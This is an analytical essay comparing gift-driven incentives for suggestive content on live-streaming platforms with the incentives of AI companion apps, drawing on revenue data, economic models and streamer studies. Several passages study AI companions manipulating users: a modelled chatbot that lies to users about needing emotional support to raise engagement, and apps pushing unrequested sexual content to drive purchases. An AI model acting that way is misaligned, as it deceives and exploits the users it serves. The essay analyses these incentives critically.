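# Sexualised content as an engagement strategy in live streaming, and what it suggests about incentives for AI companion products

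## How live streams and AI companion apps make money

Live streaming means broadcasting video or audio in real time to viewers who can comment, and usually pay, while it runs. Streamers sing, play games, sell goods or just talk. Much of the money comes from virtual gifts, which are digital items that viewers buy and send to a streamer, who can turn part of their value into cash. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a simulated friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Both businesses make money from attention and from a feeling of closeness to a person or character on a screen.

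There is evidence that this way of earning rewards streamers for suggestive presentation, even on platforms whose rules forbid it. Suggestive presentation here means dress, posture, camera framing, voice or talk meant to arouse sexual interest without explicit sexual acts. How strong is the evidence for this incentive? If the incentive is real, do companies that sell AI companions have it too, given that they have far more control over how a companion looks and talks than a platform has over its streamers?

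### From coins to cash

Paid gifting in live streams developed in China. *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) traces Chinese live streaming to users who began performing in the public video chat rooms of a service called YY. By April 2017, China had more than 200 streaming platforms and 324 million users. The basic transaction has changed little since. A viewer buys a gift, an animation shows it to everyone watching, and the platform gives the streamer part of the value and keeps the rest.

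Platforms elsewhere sell viewers a virtual currency to spend on gifts. Twitch, an American platform largely focused on gaming, sells "Bits" at roughly 100 to the dollar, according to *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (2025). TikTok launched its streaming feature, TikTok LIVE, in 2019 and added gifts the same year. By 2022, nearly 17 million Americans watched LIVE every day and more than 110,000 streamed on it.

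Those TikTok figures, and an unusually detailed account of the payment chain, come from the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit against the company. The complaint presents only Utah's side, but its description of how payments work is based mostly on TikTok's own price lists and help pages.

A TikTok viewer buys Coins with real money, joins a live session, and spends the Coins on a gift, from an "Ice Cream Cone" at one Coin to a "Lion" at 29,999. TikTok then credits the streamer (the "host") with a second token, Diamonds, at a conversion rate that it sets at its "absolute and sole discretion" under its policy. After the session, the host converts the Diamonds into dollars, which TikTok pays into a PayPal account. For a Lion that cost the viewer $299.99, the host gets at most $149.99.

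So TikTok's cut is about half, but half of what? In one paragraph Utah's lawyers describe it as up to half the cash value of the Coins, and in another as half of TikTok's *net* revenue from virtual items. The difference matters on a phone, where a 30% processing fee applies to purchases through the Apple or Google store. On TikTok's website a Coin cost about one cent in May 2024. In the phone app, one offer gave 65 Coins for 99 cents, or about 1.5 cents each before a first-purchase bonus. If the host's share is half a cent per Coin either way, $100 divides roughly like this:

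| A viewer spends $100 | On the website | In the phone app |
|---|---|---|
| App-store fee | none | $30 |
| Coins the viewer gets | about 10,000 | about 6,600 |
| Most the host can cash out | $50 | about $33 |
| Least TikTok keeps | $50 | about $37 |

An even split of net revenue would give the phone viewer's host $35, so the two readings give similar amounts. The viewer sees none of this, and the Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleges that TikTok disclosed its 50% commission only in a short article for prospective streamers. TikTok can also send a host extra Diamonds for popular content, so a host's income depends partly on what the company considers popular.

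### Followers, rankings, contests and agencies

Twitch channels with more followers don't gain paying subscribers in proportion. Following a channel is free and brings an alert when the streamer goes live. Subscribing costs money every month and buys badges, special emotes and other privileges. Viewers can also donate directly. *Monetization in online streaming platforms* (Houssard, Pilati and colleagues, 2023) matched leaked Twitch payment records from 2019 to 2021 with audience data. Among the successful streamers it examined, the lowest-earning fifth had about 17 paying subscribers per thousand followers, and the highest-earning fifth had about 8. Big channels still earned far more in total. Among roughly the top 10,000 streamers, income over the period ranged from $23,520 to $9.5 million, with a Gini index of 0.57 (0 means that everyone earns the same, 1 that one person earns everything).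 Extending the curve to all 9.2 million streamers gave a Gini index of about 0.93. This estimate is an extrapolation and mixes professionals with people who streamed once for friends, but it leaves little doubt that most streamers earn almost nothing.

Gift rankings give viewers an incentive to spend. Chinese platforms show everyone a leaderboard of the top senders and announce when one of them enters the room. In the July 2017 survey by Lu and colleagues, 66% of 527 streaming users had sent paid gifts. The share among casual viewers is probably lower, because a survey firm recruited and paid these respondents, who watched about seven hours a week on average. Many sent gifts because they liked the streamer or wanted to show support, but some were paying for attention. One interviewee pointed out that a paid gift stays on screen much longer than a comment when 10,000 other people are typing.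 Another had mostly stopped sending gifts because a 50-yuan gift gets no notice after somebody has given 1,000 yuan. TikTok also rewards spending, with 50 "gifter levels" that unlock exclusive gifts.

In TikTok's "Match", a timed contest, two hosts "battle" on screen while each rallies followers. TikTok has told hosts that the format can earn them more Diamonds. Monthly subscriptions bring in money more gradually. TikTok announced LIVE Subscription in May 2022 and promoted it as a way to bring hosts and viewers closer, with perks such as a subscriber-only chat.

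Many streamers also work with agencies, known as "guilds" or "MCNs" (multi-channel networks) in China and elsewhere, which recruit them, help with their content and advise them on how to earn. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025), a study of streamers who perform as animated avatars, reports that agencies take a sizable portion of the streamer's income. If an agency took a fifth of that income (a figure chosen only for illustration), the streamer would keep about $26 of the phone viewer's $100. The agency earns more when viewers send more gifts, so it has the same reason as the platform to care which streams attract gifts.

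### How companion apps charge

With a companion app there is usually no performer to pay. The company sells the relationship itself and keeps what the app store leaves.

The simplest method is a subscription. Character.AI, where users chat with characters made by other users, earned most of its 2025 revenue from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Other apps sell in-app currency as well as subscriptions. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) in November 2025, bought a little in-app currency on each, then bought a subscription and recorded what it unlocked.

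All five apps had an in-app currency of tokens, which users buy with real money and spend on items for the character or on more or better AI-generated content. Like TikTok's Coins, the tokens make prices harder to judge, and they tend to leave a small unspent balance that gives users a reason to come back. Image generation is often a paid feature. Some apps also show advertising. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the researchers opened a chat.

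Two features of AI companion apps resemble features of live streaming. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level and unlock features such as more "intimacy", much as spending raises a gifter's level on TikTok. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot also run marketplaces where users publish characters for others to chat with. The marketplaces display each character's usage and ratings, and the apps pay in-app currency to the creators of popular characters. These creators are somewhat like streamers, since they are outsiders who compete for attention under the company's rules, but they earn in-app currency rather than a living.

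Subscriptions, advertising and in-app currency reward companies for different things. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and earns nothing directly, so the company's income depends on retention, the share of users still using and paying for the app after a given time. With advertising, the extra hour brings income. With in-app currency, the company gains most at the moments when a user wants something enough to buy it. Of the three, this method most resembles gifting on live streams.

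Character.AI held its users' attention but still lost money. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's then chief executive put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, and its annualised revenue at just over $30 million, or about $1.50 per user. The company pushed harder on advertising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising income grew fivefold in 13 months, but computing made up 45% of costs and the losses continued. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy protection to sell itself under court supervision.

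*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) draws a conclusion in its title that seems too broad to rest on one company. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational trouble. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it was facing lawsuits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. It is safer to conclude that a companion service can hold people for more than an hour a day and still not get them to pay. A company in that position has a strong motive to find out what its users will pay for.

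### How big the companion market is

The data firm Appfigures counted 16 active AI companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* notes that Appfigures left out apps that had launched since 2022 and later disappeared from the stores. The earlier counts are therefore too low, and the number of apps grew by less than the figures suggest. The same article puts the apps' revenue at $82 million for the first half of 2025.

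That revenue figure covers only mobile apps, so it probably understates the total revenue of the services behind them. *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025) gives an Appfigures estimate that Character.AI's app first passed $1 million a month, after store fees, in August 2025. An annual rate of $30 million is $2.5 million a month, so well over $1 million a month apparently went to store fees or came from other sources, such as the website.

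The trade site DatingNews reports more recent estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Americans spent about 705 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 580 million a year earlier. About 130 companion apps added new AI features in the first half of 2026. That count is a rough minimum for the number of apps under active development, not an update of the earlier figure of 337.

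Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. In Sensor Tower's survey, 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used a companion app in the past three months, and only a third of those said they wanted companionship from it. Yet Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. Differences in age and time window can't explain a gap that wide, so the surveys very likely covered different products. Figures for a single company can be just as hard to interpret. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) says the company has over 20 million monthly users, but also that 180 million people use its website each month. The second number looks like a count of visits.

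Data on companion apps has two gaps that bear directly on sexual content. First, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a widely read ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, now leaves out products designed primarily for sexual use, and Moore warns readers not to take this as a fall in demand. Second, many people with AI companions don't use a companion app. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, ChatGPT accounted for 36.7% of the platforms in use, Character.AI for 2.6% and Replika for 1.6%. One forum can't represent everyone, but a count of companion apps clearly misses many people who use other AI products for companionship.

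### Three kinds of content, and who asked for it

Explicit sexual content shows or describes nudity or sexual acts. Suggestive presentation stops short of that, and the Chinese word *cabian*, or "edge-ball", describes material at the edge of what the rules allow. A good-looking person singing in a jumper is neither explicit nor suggestive, so if ordinarily attractive streamers earn more, that alone does not show that sexualised content pays.

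Sources often group physical attractiveness, suggestive content and explicit sexual content together, or combine them with unrelated things. When Lu and colleagues grouped survey answers about what keeps viewers engaged, one factor, "aesthetics", combined the streamer's appearance with the look of the app and the decoration of the room. It scored 3.84 out of 5, behind the content and form of the stream at 4.29, but the score doesn't show how much looks mattered, let alone sex. Rauh and colleagues use a category called "objectification and erotica" that runs from pictures of women in revealing clothes to messages describing sexual acts. Utah's lawyers move between describing "sexually suggestive" streams and nudity in exchange for gifts. There are reasons for each grouping, but a total from any of them can't show which kind of content brings in the money.

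It also matters whether the user or the product initiates the sexual content. An adult who downloads an app for erotic role-play with a chatbot has sought it out. The researcher who set up Linky saw erotic material before stating any preference about whom to chat with, and the app later promoted more of it through notifications. Similarly, some viewers search for sexualised streams, while others are shown them in TikTok's "For You" feed. Content that users seek out is evidence of demand, whereas content that a product pushes is evidence of the company's choices, or at least of what its recommendation system has learned to promote. Revenue figures can't separate the two, because a purchase that follows an unrequested message is recorded in the same way as one the user set out to make.

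## Why payment for attention can favour suggestive content

A streaming platform can end up promoting suggestive streams without anyone at the company deciding to. It is enough that the ranking system favours streams that receive more gifts, that some viewers give a little more to suggestive streams, and that other streamers notice and copy them.

### The ranking loop

Some platforms use gifts to rank streams. *MMBee* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video and streaming company, that predicts which viewers will send gifts to which streamers and uses the predictions to recommend streams. The system draws on past gifts and on what is happening in the stream at that moment, and it outperformed the alternatives in live tests on Kuaishou's users. It optimises for gifts regardless of what prompts them. *Motivations and Expectations for Virtual Gift-Giving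 in Douyin Live Streams* (Klug, 2021) also cites earlier research that viewers are more willing to give when they see others giving.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could run. Streamer A sings, and Streamer B sings equally well but adds suggestive presentation. Viewers give A an average of 20 cents each and B 25 cents. Each evening the platform divides 1,000 viewers between them, evenly on the first evening and then in proportion to the previous evening's gifts.

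| Evening | Viewers, A | Viewers, B | Gifts, A | Gifts, B | All gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | $100 | $125 | $225 |
| 2 | 444 | 556 | $89 | $139 | $228 |
| 3 | 390 | 610 | $78 | $152 | $230 |
| 4 | 339 | 661 | $68 | $165 | $233 |
| 5 | 291 | 709 | $58 | $177 | $235 |

B's advantage per viewer stays at 25%, but by the fifth evening B earns three times as much as A. Total gifts have risen by less than 5%, so the platform gains little from the shift. A, however, earns over 40% less than on the first evening and has a strong reason to change.

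If A copies B on the sixth evening, A earns about $62 instead of $49 but doesn't regain the lost viewers, because two streamers who earn the same per viewer keep their existing shares of the audience. To win viewers back, A has to go further than B, which gives B a reason to respond. If viewers have a fixed budget for gifts, both streamers end up more suggestive without increasing their combined earnings.

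The example leaves out a lot, including that viewers get bored, new ones arrive, and a real ranking system can weigh signals besides gifts. The extra five cents is also an assumption. If viewers gave more to funny streamers, the same loop would favour jokes. Gift totals also measure money rather than how many viewers prefer a stream. If ten viewers in every thousand each gave B an extra $5, that would produce the whole five-cent difference, even if the other 990 would rather just hear the singing.

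Platform rules limit how suggestive streams become, but they do not remove the incentive to be suggestive. Gifts may rise gradually as a stream becomes more suggestive, while the risk of a ban jumps near the point where moderators act. A streamer who weighs the two will stop just short of that point, as edge-ball content does.

### When people watch more than they want to

Even if suggestive streams hold people longer, those people do not necessarily like them more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences, impulsive and considered. On impulse, the user takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to that impulse. On considered judgement, the user decides whether to visit the platform at all, and would like to leave once they have had enough. The paper counts only the considered preferences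 as what the user really wants.

The model needs four quantities. An item is worth *v* on average to the user's considered self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each item there is a probability *q* that the user still wants more, which they call the content's "span". There is also a probability *p* that impulse carries the user on to the next item regardless, which they call its "moreishness". Then:

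expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wanted. The second covers the part after that, when the user has had enough and keeps going anyway. With invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
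|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| More substance (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.75) | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will bear (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.83) | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and a company that sees only session length can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the platform goes slightly beyond that setting, the user stops visiting. The company would see engagement grow steadily until the user suddenly left.

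The platform in this model tries to make users happy but goes wrong because it takes behaviour as proof of preference. The model also assumes that items are independent, that content doesn't change in response to the user during a session, and that users correctly foresee how a visit will go. The last assumption is doubtful for someone who has just installed a companion app. A user who underestimates *p* could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

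The model doesn't establish whether suggestive content is moreish in this sense, and many adults may, on reflection, be happy to have watched a suggestive stream. Kleinberg and his co-authors also consider a case in which moreishness and value rise together. If value rises fast enough, some moreishness is good for the user, but optimising for engagement produces too much of it. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect too much suggestive content, but it doesn't imply that the right amount is none.

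There is experimental evidence that content people wouldn't ask for can hold their attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and those users spent less time there. Toxic posts are very different from suggestive streams, so this supports only the general mechanism. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the related argument that clicks and viewing times over-represent fast, emotional reactions. However, some research still treats engagement as a measure of welfare, including *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), a model of competition between creators.

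*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds directly on this work and examines what users can do for themselves. In its main case, one kind of item is more tempting and holds everyone longer, but some users would get more out of the other kind. These users can steer the algorithm only by refusing tempting items, and they give up a little enjoyment each time. If a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and the better one for five, the user has to refuse the tempting one more than half the time. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register dislike, makes steering the algorithm much easier.

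One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with validating replies, even if this delays the user's progress. Someone who wants conversation from an AI companion but keeps responding to its flirtation is in a similar position. The model also requires the algorithm to already have information on how each type of user behaves.

### When creators compete for a place in the ranking

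Those models take the supply of content as given. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) lets creators decide what to make. Each creator produces one item and chooses how much quality and how many "gaming tricks" to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality makes the item better for the user, while tricks make it worse. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would still accept, and creators gain only from being shown.

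A version of their main example, again with invented numbers, shows why a creator would add tricks. Let engagement equal quality plus tricks, and let the user's benefit equal 1 + quality − half the tricks. A unit of quality costs the creator 1 and a unit of tricks costs 0.1. A creator who puts in 0.5 of quality and no tricks gets engagement of 0.5, and the user gets a benefit of 1.5. Adding 3 units of tricks costs another 0.3 and raises engagement to 3.5, but the user's benefit drops to zero. The user still accepts the item at zero, but would leave if the creator added more tricks without also adding quality.

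So quality and tricks tend to rise together. This makes streamers' earnings hard to study, because the most suggestive streams may also have the best lighting, singing and conversation, and a researcher who simply compared streams would attribute all the income to the suggestiveness. Immorlica and colleagues checked for the pattern in Twitter data in which 1,730 people had rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. I'd give this little weight, because likes stand in for quality here and are themselves a form of engagement.

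Two of their other results are relevant to streaming. First, if all users are alike and would get some benefit even from an item made with no effort, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending at random, because competition among creators drives users' benefit towards zero. With two types of user, either method can leave users better off. Second, when tricks take more effort, users can end up with lower-quality content. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they put more effort into them and have less left for everything else. If a platform makes edge-ball content harder to produce but still ranks by engagement, streamers might therefore put their effort into evading moderators.

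This model fits suggestive streams imperfectly. Its tricks are by definition unpleasant for every user, but some viewers come for the suggestive presentation, which for them is part of the stream's quality.

A recent successor, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), points the other way. It studies an advertising-funded platform that uses exposure to motivate creators. In its model, more exposure leads to more effort, better content and more viewers, so the loop improves what people see. This happens because creators in the model can put effort only into quality, not into tricks.

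Chen and colleagues also find an "attention cliff", where the best algorithm gives no attention to creators below a certain ability and a substantial amount to those just above it. If real platforms work like this, a streamer near the threshold has a lot to gain from a small boost, and suggestive presentation is one that needs little equipment or training. This is an inference from their model, not one of its results.

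### What another message is worth to a companion app

With a companion app, the question is how much the company earns when a user chats more. For one user in one month, profit is roughly:

profit = *S* + *kx* − *cm* − *L*

*S* is subscription income after store fees. *k* is the number of extras the user buys, such as images or packs of messages, and *x* is the company's margin on each. *m* is the number of messages, and *c* is the computing cost of each. *L* is the expected cost of lawsuits, app-store penalties and damage to the company's reputation. If monthly retention is *r*, a user stays for 1/(1 − *r*) months on average, and total profit per user is the monthly profit multiplied by that number.

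The figures in the table are also invented. A $10 subscription leaves $7 after a 30% store fee, each message costs 0.2 cents, and each $1 image leaves 65 cents after the fee and computing. The table leaves out *L*.

| Case | Messages a month | Monthly profit | Average stay | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 80% retention | 1,000 | $5.00 | 5 months | $25.00 |
| Twice the chat, 80% retention | 2,000 | $3.00 | 5 months | $15.00 |
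| Same chat, 90% retention | 1,000 | $5.00 | 10 months | $50.00 |
| Twice the chat, 90% retention | 2,000 | $3.00 | 10 months | $30.00 |
| Starting point plus ten images a month | 1,000 | $11.50 | 5 months | $57.50 |

On these numbers, doubling the amount of chat raises profit only if it makes the average user stay more than two-thirds longer. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of how AI companies set prices, finds the same problem in business software, where heavy users on unmetered plans can become unprofitable. Selling images changes the calculation. If 100 more flirtatious messages lead to one more image sale, the company spends 20 cents on computing and gains 65 cents. The messages now help sell images, which is why this kind of pricing resembles gifting.

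*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) claims both that longer sessions bring companion platforms more revenue and that flat-rate users would bankrupt a personal AI agent. Both claims can be true under different pricing models, and a plan can also combine these models. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people trying to leave AI companions, described limits on dialogue, which the study treats as a way to make money from interaction. Once a plan has a limit, the platform can try to sell an upgrade to a user who doesn't want the conversation to end.

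Two economic models suggest that subscriptions give companies less reason than advertising to offer addictive features or harmful content. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), users prefer to join less addictive services but spend more time on addictive ones after joining. Companies that earn from attention therefore have a reason to add addictive features, while companies that charge a fixed price add none. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) similarly finds that harmful content can be profitable under advertising but lowers what people will pay for a subscription. This result holds only without network effects, meaning that the presence of other users doesn't give people a reason to stay.

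Both results concern things users would rather not have, whereas many adults will happily pay for erotic role-play. A subscription therefore gives the company a strong reason to offer it, but should weaken the incentive to push sexual content at people who didn't ask for it. Even then, a company might find that unrequested intimacy improves retention.

Competition may not help much either. Ichihashi and Kim show that more competition makes services more addictive when users have no spare attention, because each company gains by taking time from its rivals. Competition has the opposite effect when attention is plentiful. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) includes an example in which an app's best response to more addictive rivals is to become more addictive itself.

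Advertising, which does reward minutes, is already a serious business for chatbots. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of August 2026. However, adverts can drive paying customers away. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) finds that a company should show an advert only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. *Monetizing Intelligence* also notes that the price of computing has fallen sharply for models of comparable performance. As *c* falls, long conversations cost less, which weakens the main financial reason to keep them short.

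The remaining term, *L*, is the expected cost of trouble. Suppose more sexual content would bring in an extra $200,000 a month. If a ban or a court judgment would cost a small standalone company $1 million, the content pays as long as the monthly chance of either is below 20%. For a company with $50 million of other business at risk, the threshold is 0.4%. Two companies with identical chatbots and users could therefore make opposite decisions.

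### A performer that the company controls

A streaming platform can only influence its performers. It sets the ranking and the rules, and agencies coach streamers, but the streamers decide what to do on camera. An AI companion company trains or instructs the model and chooses how the character looks. If it learns that flirtation increases revenue, it can make every character more flirtatious at once. It can remove the flirtation just as quickly, and it will find it harder to blame a performer for breaking the rules. Marketplaces for user-made characters are a partial exception, and the ranking loop applies to them much as it does to streaming.

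The developer also controls what the companion tells users about themselves. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot whose developer chooses its messages to maximise engagement. Users aren't sure whether they need support, and they keep talking only if they think it's likely enough that they do. In the model, engagement is highest when the chatbot tells the truth to everyone who needs support and sometimes tells users who don't need it that they do.

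Suppose one user in five needs support, and users keep talking if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. The chatbot can then mislead a quarter of the users who are fine, so that 40% of all users stay to talk, compared with 20% for an honest chatbot. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that users lose nothing on average, but they compare the deceptive chatbot with one that gives users no useful information. Compared with an honest chatbot, users in this example lose a fifth of their benefit. People who know their own state of mind better are harder to mislead. The model does not include sexual content, but it is still relevant because a single developer sets the policy for every conversation, which no streaming platform can do with its performers.

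Everyone watching a stream sees the same content, so a streamer who becomes more sexual to please the biggest spenders may lose other viewers. An AI companion can be explicit with some users and not with others. A company could use this to spare people who don't want sexual content, or to find out which users will pay for it. Streamers learn what works by trial and imitation, whereas a company can train a model on data showing which replies kept people talking or led to a purchase. Researchers have begun to test the effects of such training.

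A companion product has no human performer who takes a share of the money, gets tired or refuses. But a streamer can perform for 10,000 viewers with no more effort than for 100, while each additional companion user requires more computing. Viewers also send gifts partly to join in with a crowd or outbid rivals. One told Lu and colleagues that gifts floating across the screen were like glow sticks at a concert. Private chat with a companion has no audience, so it lacks these motives.

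### Predictions

If this account is right, evidence from the two markets should bear out the following.

1. The same streamer gets more gifts per viewer when the stream is more suggestive. If the difference disappears once a study allows for skill, looks and hours streamed, the ranking loop has nothing to amplify.
2. Suggestive streams cluster just inside the line that moderators enforce, and the cluster moves when the line does. If streamers pay no attention to enforcement, the incentive is either weaker than the theory implies or too strong for the penalties to matter.
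3. Companion apps that sell images, messages or tokens bring up sex unprompted more often than apps with a flat subscription, especially just before a request for payment. Equal rates would count against the profit argument.
4. Chatbots trained on engagement become more suggestive with users who respond to it, even if nobody instructs them to. If users leave instead, the same training should make chatbots less suggestive.
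5. Companies hold back when the expected loss exceeds the extra income. Large companies with other products to protect should restrict sexual content first, especially after a lawsuit or an app-store warning, and relax when age checks or new rules lower the risk. The revenue model should matter too. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, treat moderation of social media as a trade-off between the users it drives away and those it attracts. As Yildirim, Zhang and Liu explain in an essay on that work, platforms funded by advertising are likelier to moderate than subscription platforms, but do it less aggressively. If small standalone apps with little to lose restrict sexual content as early as the large companies do, something other than expected cost is driving the decision.

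## What stream recordings and earnings data show

To find out whether streamers earn more by being more suggestive, researchers need to measure both how suggestive a stream is and how much viewers paid during it. Most studies of stream recordings or viewer gifts measure only one of the two.

### Sexualised clips on Twitch

In September and October 2022, Kristel Anciones-Anguita and Mirian Checa-Romero collected 1,920 popular clips from Twitch. According to Dolan (2024), in *Researchers uncover ‘pornification’ trend among female streamers on Twitch*, they rated the level of sexualisation based on the streamer's clothing, exposed body parts, posture and behaviour, and on what the camera focused on. They classed 389 women and 2 men as "hypersexual" and another 190 women and 5 men as "sexual", together just over 30% of the sample.

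The gap between women and men is far too wide to be an artefact of how the clips were coded. But the 30% figure is a poor guide to Twitch as a whole, because the researchers sampled by category. Their categories included "Pools, Hot Tubs & Beaches" and ASMR (quiet, close-up sounds that some people find relaxing), where sexualised streams were much more common than in gaming. Suppose 10% of gaming clips and 80% of hot-tub clips are sexualised. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 45% of clips would be sexualised. If hot-tub streams made up 1% of viewing and gaming the rest, sexualised streams would account for less than 11% of viewing.

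A hot tub can also raise several parts of the score at once. Swimwear counts as revealing clothing, it exposes more of the body, and a wide shot of a pool brings the whole body into the frame. A streamer who just sits and chats could score high without any suggestive behaviour. This may partly explain why twice as many women ended up in the "hypersexual" group as in the "sexual" one.

Anciones-Anguita told Dolan that some streamers turn to sexualised content to attract audiences. That may well be true, but the study can't confirm it, because all the clips were popular and income wasn't measured. There would be no sign of an advantage if 30% of unpopular clips were sexualised too, but the advantage could be large if only 5% were. The study does show that sexualised streams can find a big audience on Twitch and that women make nearly all of them.

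### Gifts by category and gender

The tracking site Toubang records gifts on Chinese platforms. From November 25 to December 25, probably in 2021, streamers in the "beauties and star-show" section received an average of about 16,000 yuan each, while the average for each of three popular games was no more than 1,000 yuan.

Part of that gap may come from the many tiny gaming channels. But in 17 days of December gift records from the platform Huya, which leave out the smallest channels, beauty streamers still averaged about 13,700 yuan each, compared with 3,500 for *League of Legends* streamers. The *League of Legends* streamers drew about 65% more comments each, so their viewers were hardly less involved, but they paid less. The beauty section also mixes looks with performance, so its higher income could come from either.

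The type of stream affects earnings even when the performer stays the same. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* includes a close look at 324 streams by ten VTubers, who perform as animated avatars on YouTube. They streamed games most often, but chatting sessions tended to bring in a larger share of their Superchats, which are paid messages that stay highlighted in the chat. Talking to viewers apparently earns more than playing games, whatever the streamer looks like.

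In April 2021, women were 8 of the top 200 streamers on Twitch, up from 3 a year earlier. *It Sucks for Me, and It Sucks for Them* (Guajardo, 2022) uses these numbers to reject the popular belief that women, and attractive women in particular, have an unfair advantage. The numbers do suggest that women find it harder to reach the top. If women were a fifth of all streamers, for example, a man would be six times as likely as a woman to make the top 200.

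Still, the numbers cover women in general and don't isolate those who use suggestive presentation. Women could be at a large disadvantage overall and partly offset it by being suggestive, which would give them more reason to try. Suggestive presentation also has drawbacks. Guajardo cites research that people see attractive women as less competent, and that groups of men check women's streams for dress-code violations to report. A streamer who loses her channel also loses her followers and subscription income.

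A more recent study, *Gendered Pixels* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 94,227 streams by 867 streamers on Douyu, a Chinese platform known mainly for games, together with the streamers' earnings and audience engagement. Women were more likely than men to use webcams and beauty filters, but they benefited less from using a webcam.

This result counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which viewers pay women mainly for how they look. If that were the main reason, a webcam should help women more than men, because it lets viewers see them. But a webcam isn't suggestive in itself, and women still benefited from using one, though less than men did. The comparison may also be skewed. If nearly all women on Douyu use a webcam, the few who don't could be unusual, such as expert players with an established following, and their high earnings would make the webcam look less valuable.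 The average could also hide large differences between women. If one woman in ten gained a lot from a suggestive webcam stream and the other nine gained almost nothing from showing their faces, the average benefit would be low.

Women's earnings also depend on factors unrelated to presentation. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* cites Wolff and Shen (2024), who found that moderating the chat raised engagement and donations on Twitch, with a much larger effect for female streamers. A woman who hires good moderators and changes her outfits in the same month could easily misjudge which change raised her earnings.

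### Attractive streamers

Several studies have measured streamers' attractiveness, which is easier to measure than suggestiveness. Chen, Huang and Zhao (2022), in *The moderating effect of appearance on the impact of performance rankings*, matched 42,166 streams on YY with the tips viewers sent over six months of 2020. The 293 streamers sang, danced or hosted talk shows. Six young people who often watched live streams rated each streamer's looks from a photograph. The correlation between attractiveness and daily tips was 0.137.

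Attractiveness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in daily tips, but tips vary so much across days and streamers that their standard deviation is more than twice the mean. On these figures, a streamer whose attractiveness was one standard deviation above average could expect tips about 29% above average. The advantage falls to about 16% in a model that controls for time spent streaming and for how the streamer's tips compared with those of rivals. This lower figure may be an underestimate, because attractive streamers may outrank their rivals partly thanks to their looks.

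Attractiveness probably helps streamers earn tips, but it doesn't stand out from the other factors. Time spent streaming had nearly the same correlation with tips, at 0.138. Looking competent, trustworthy or likeable each had a correlation of about 0.10, and these ratings overlap heavily with attractiveness. The evidence on looks is also weaker than 42,166 streams might suggest, because each streamer had only one set of ratings.

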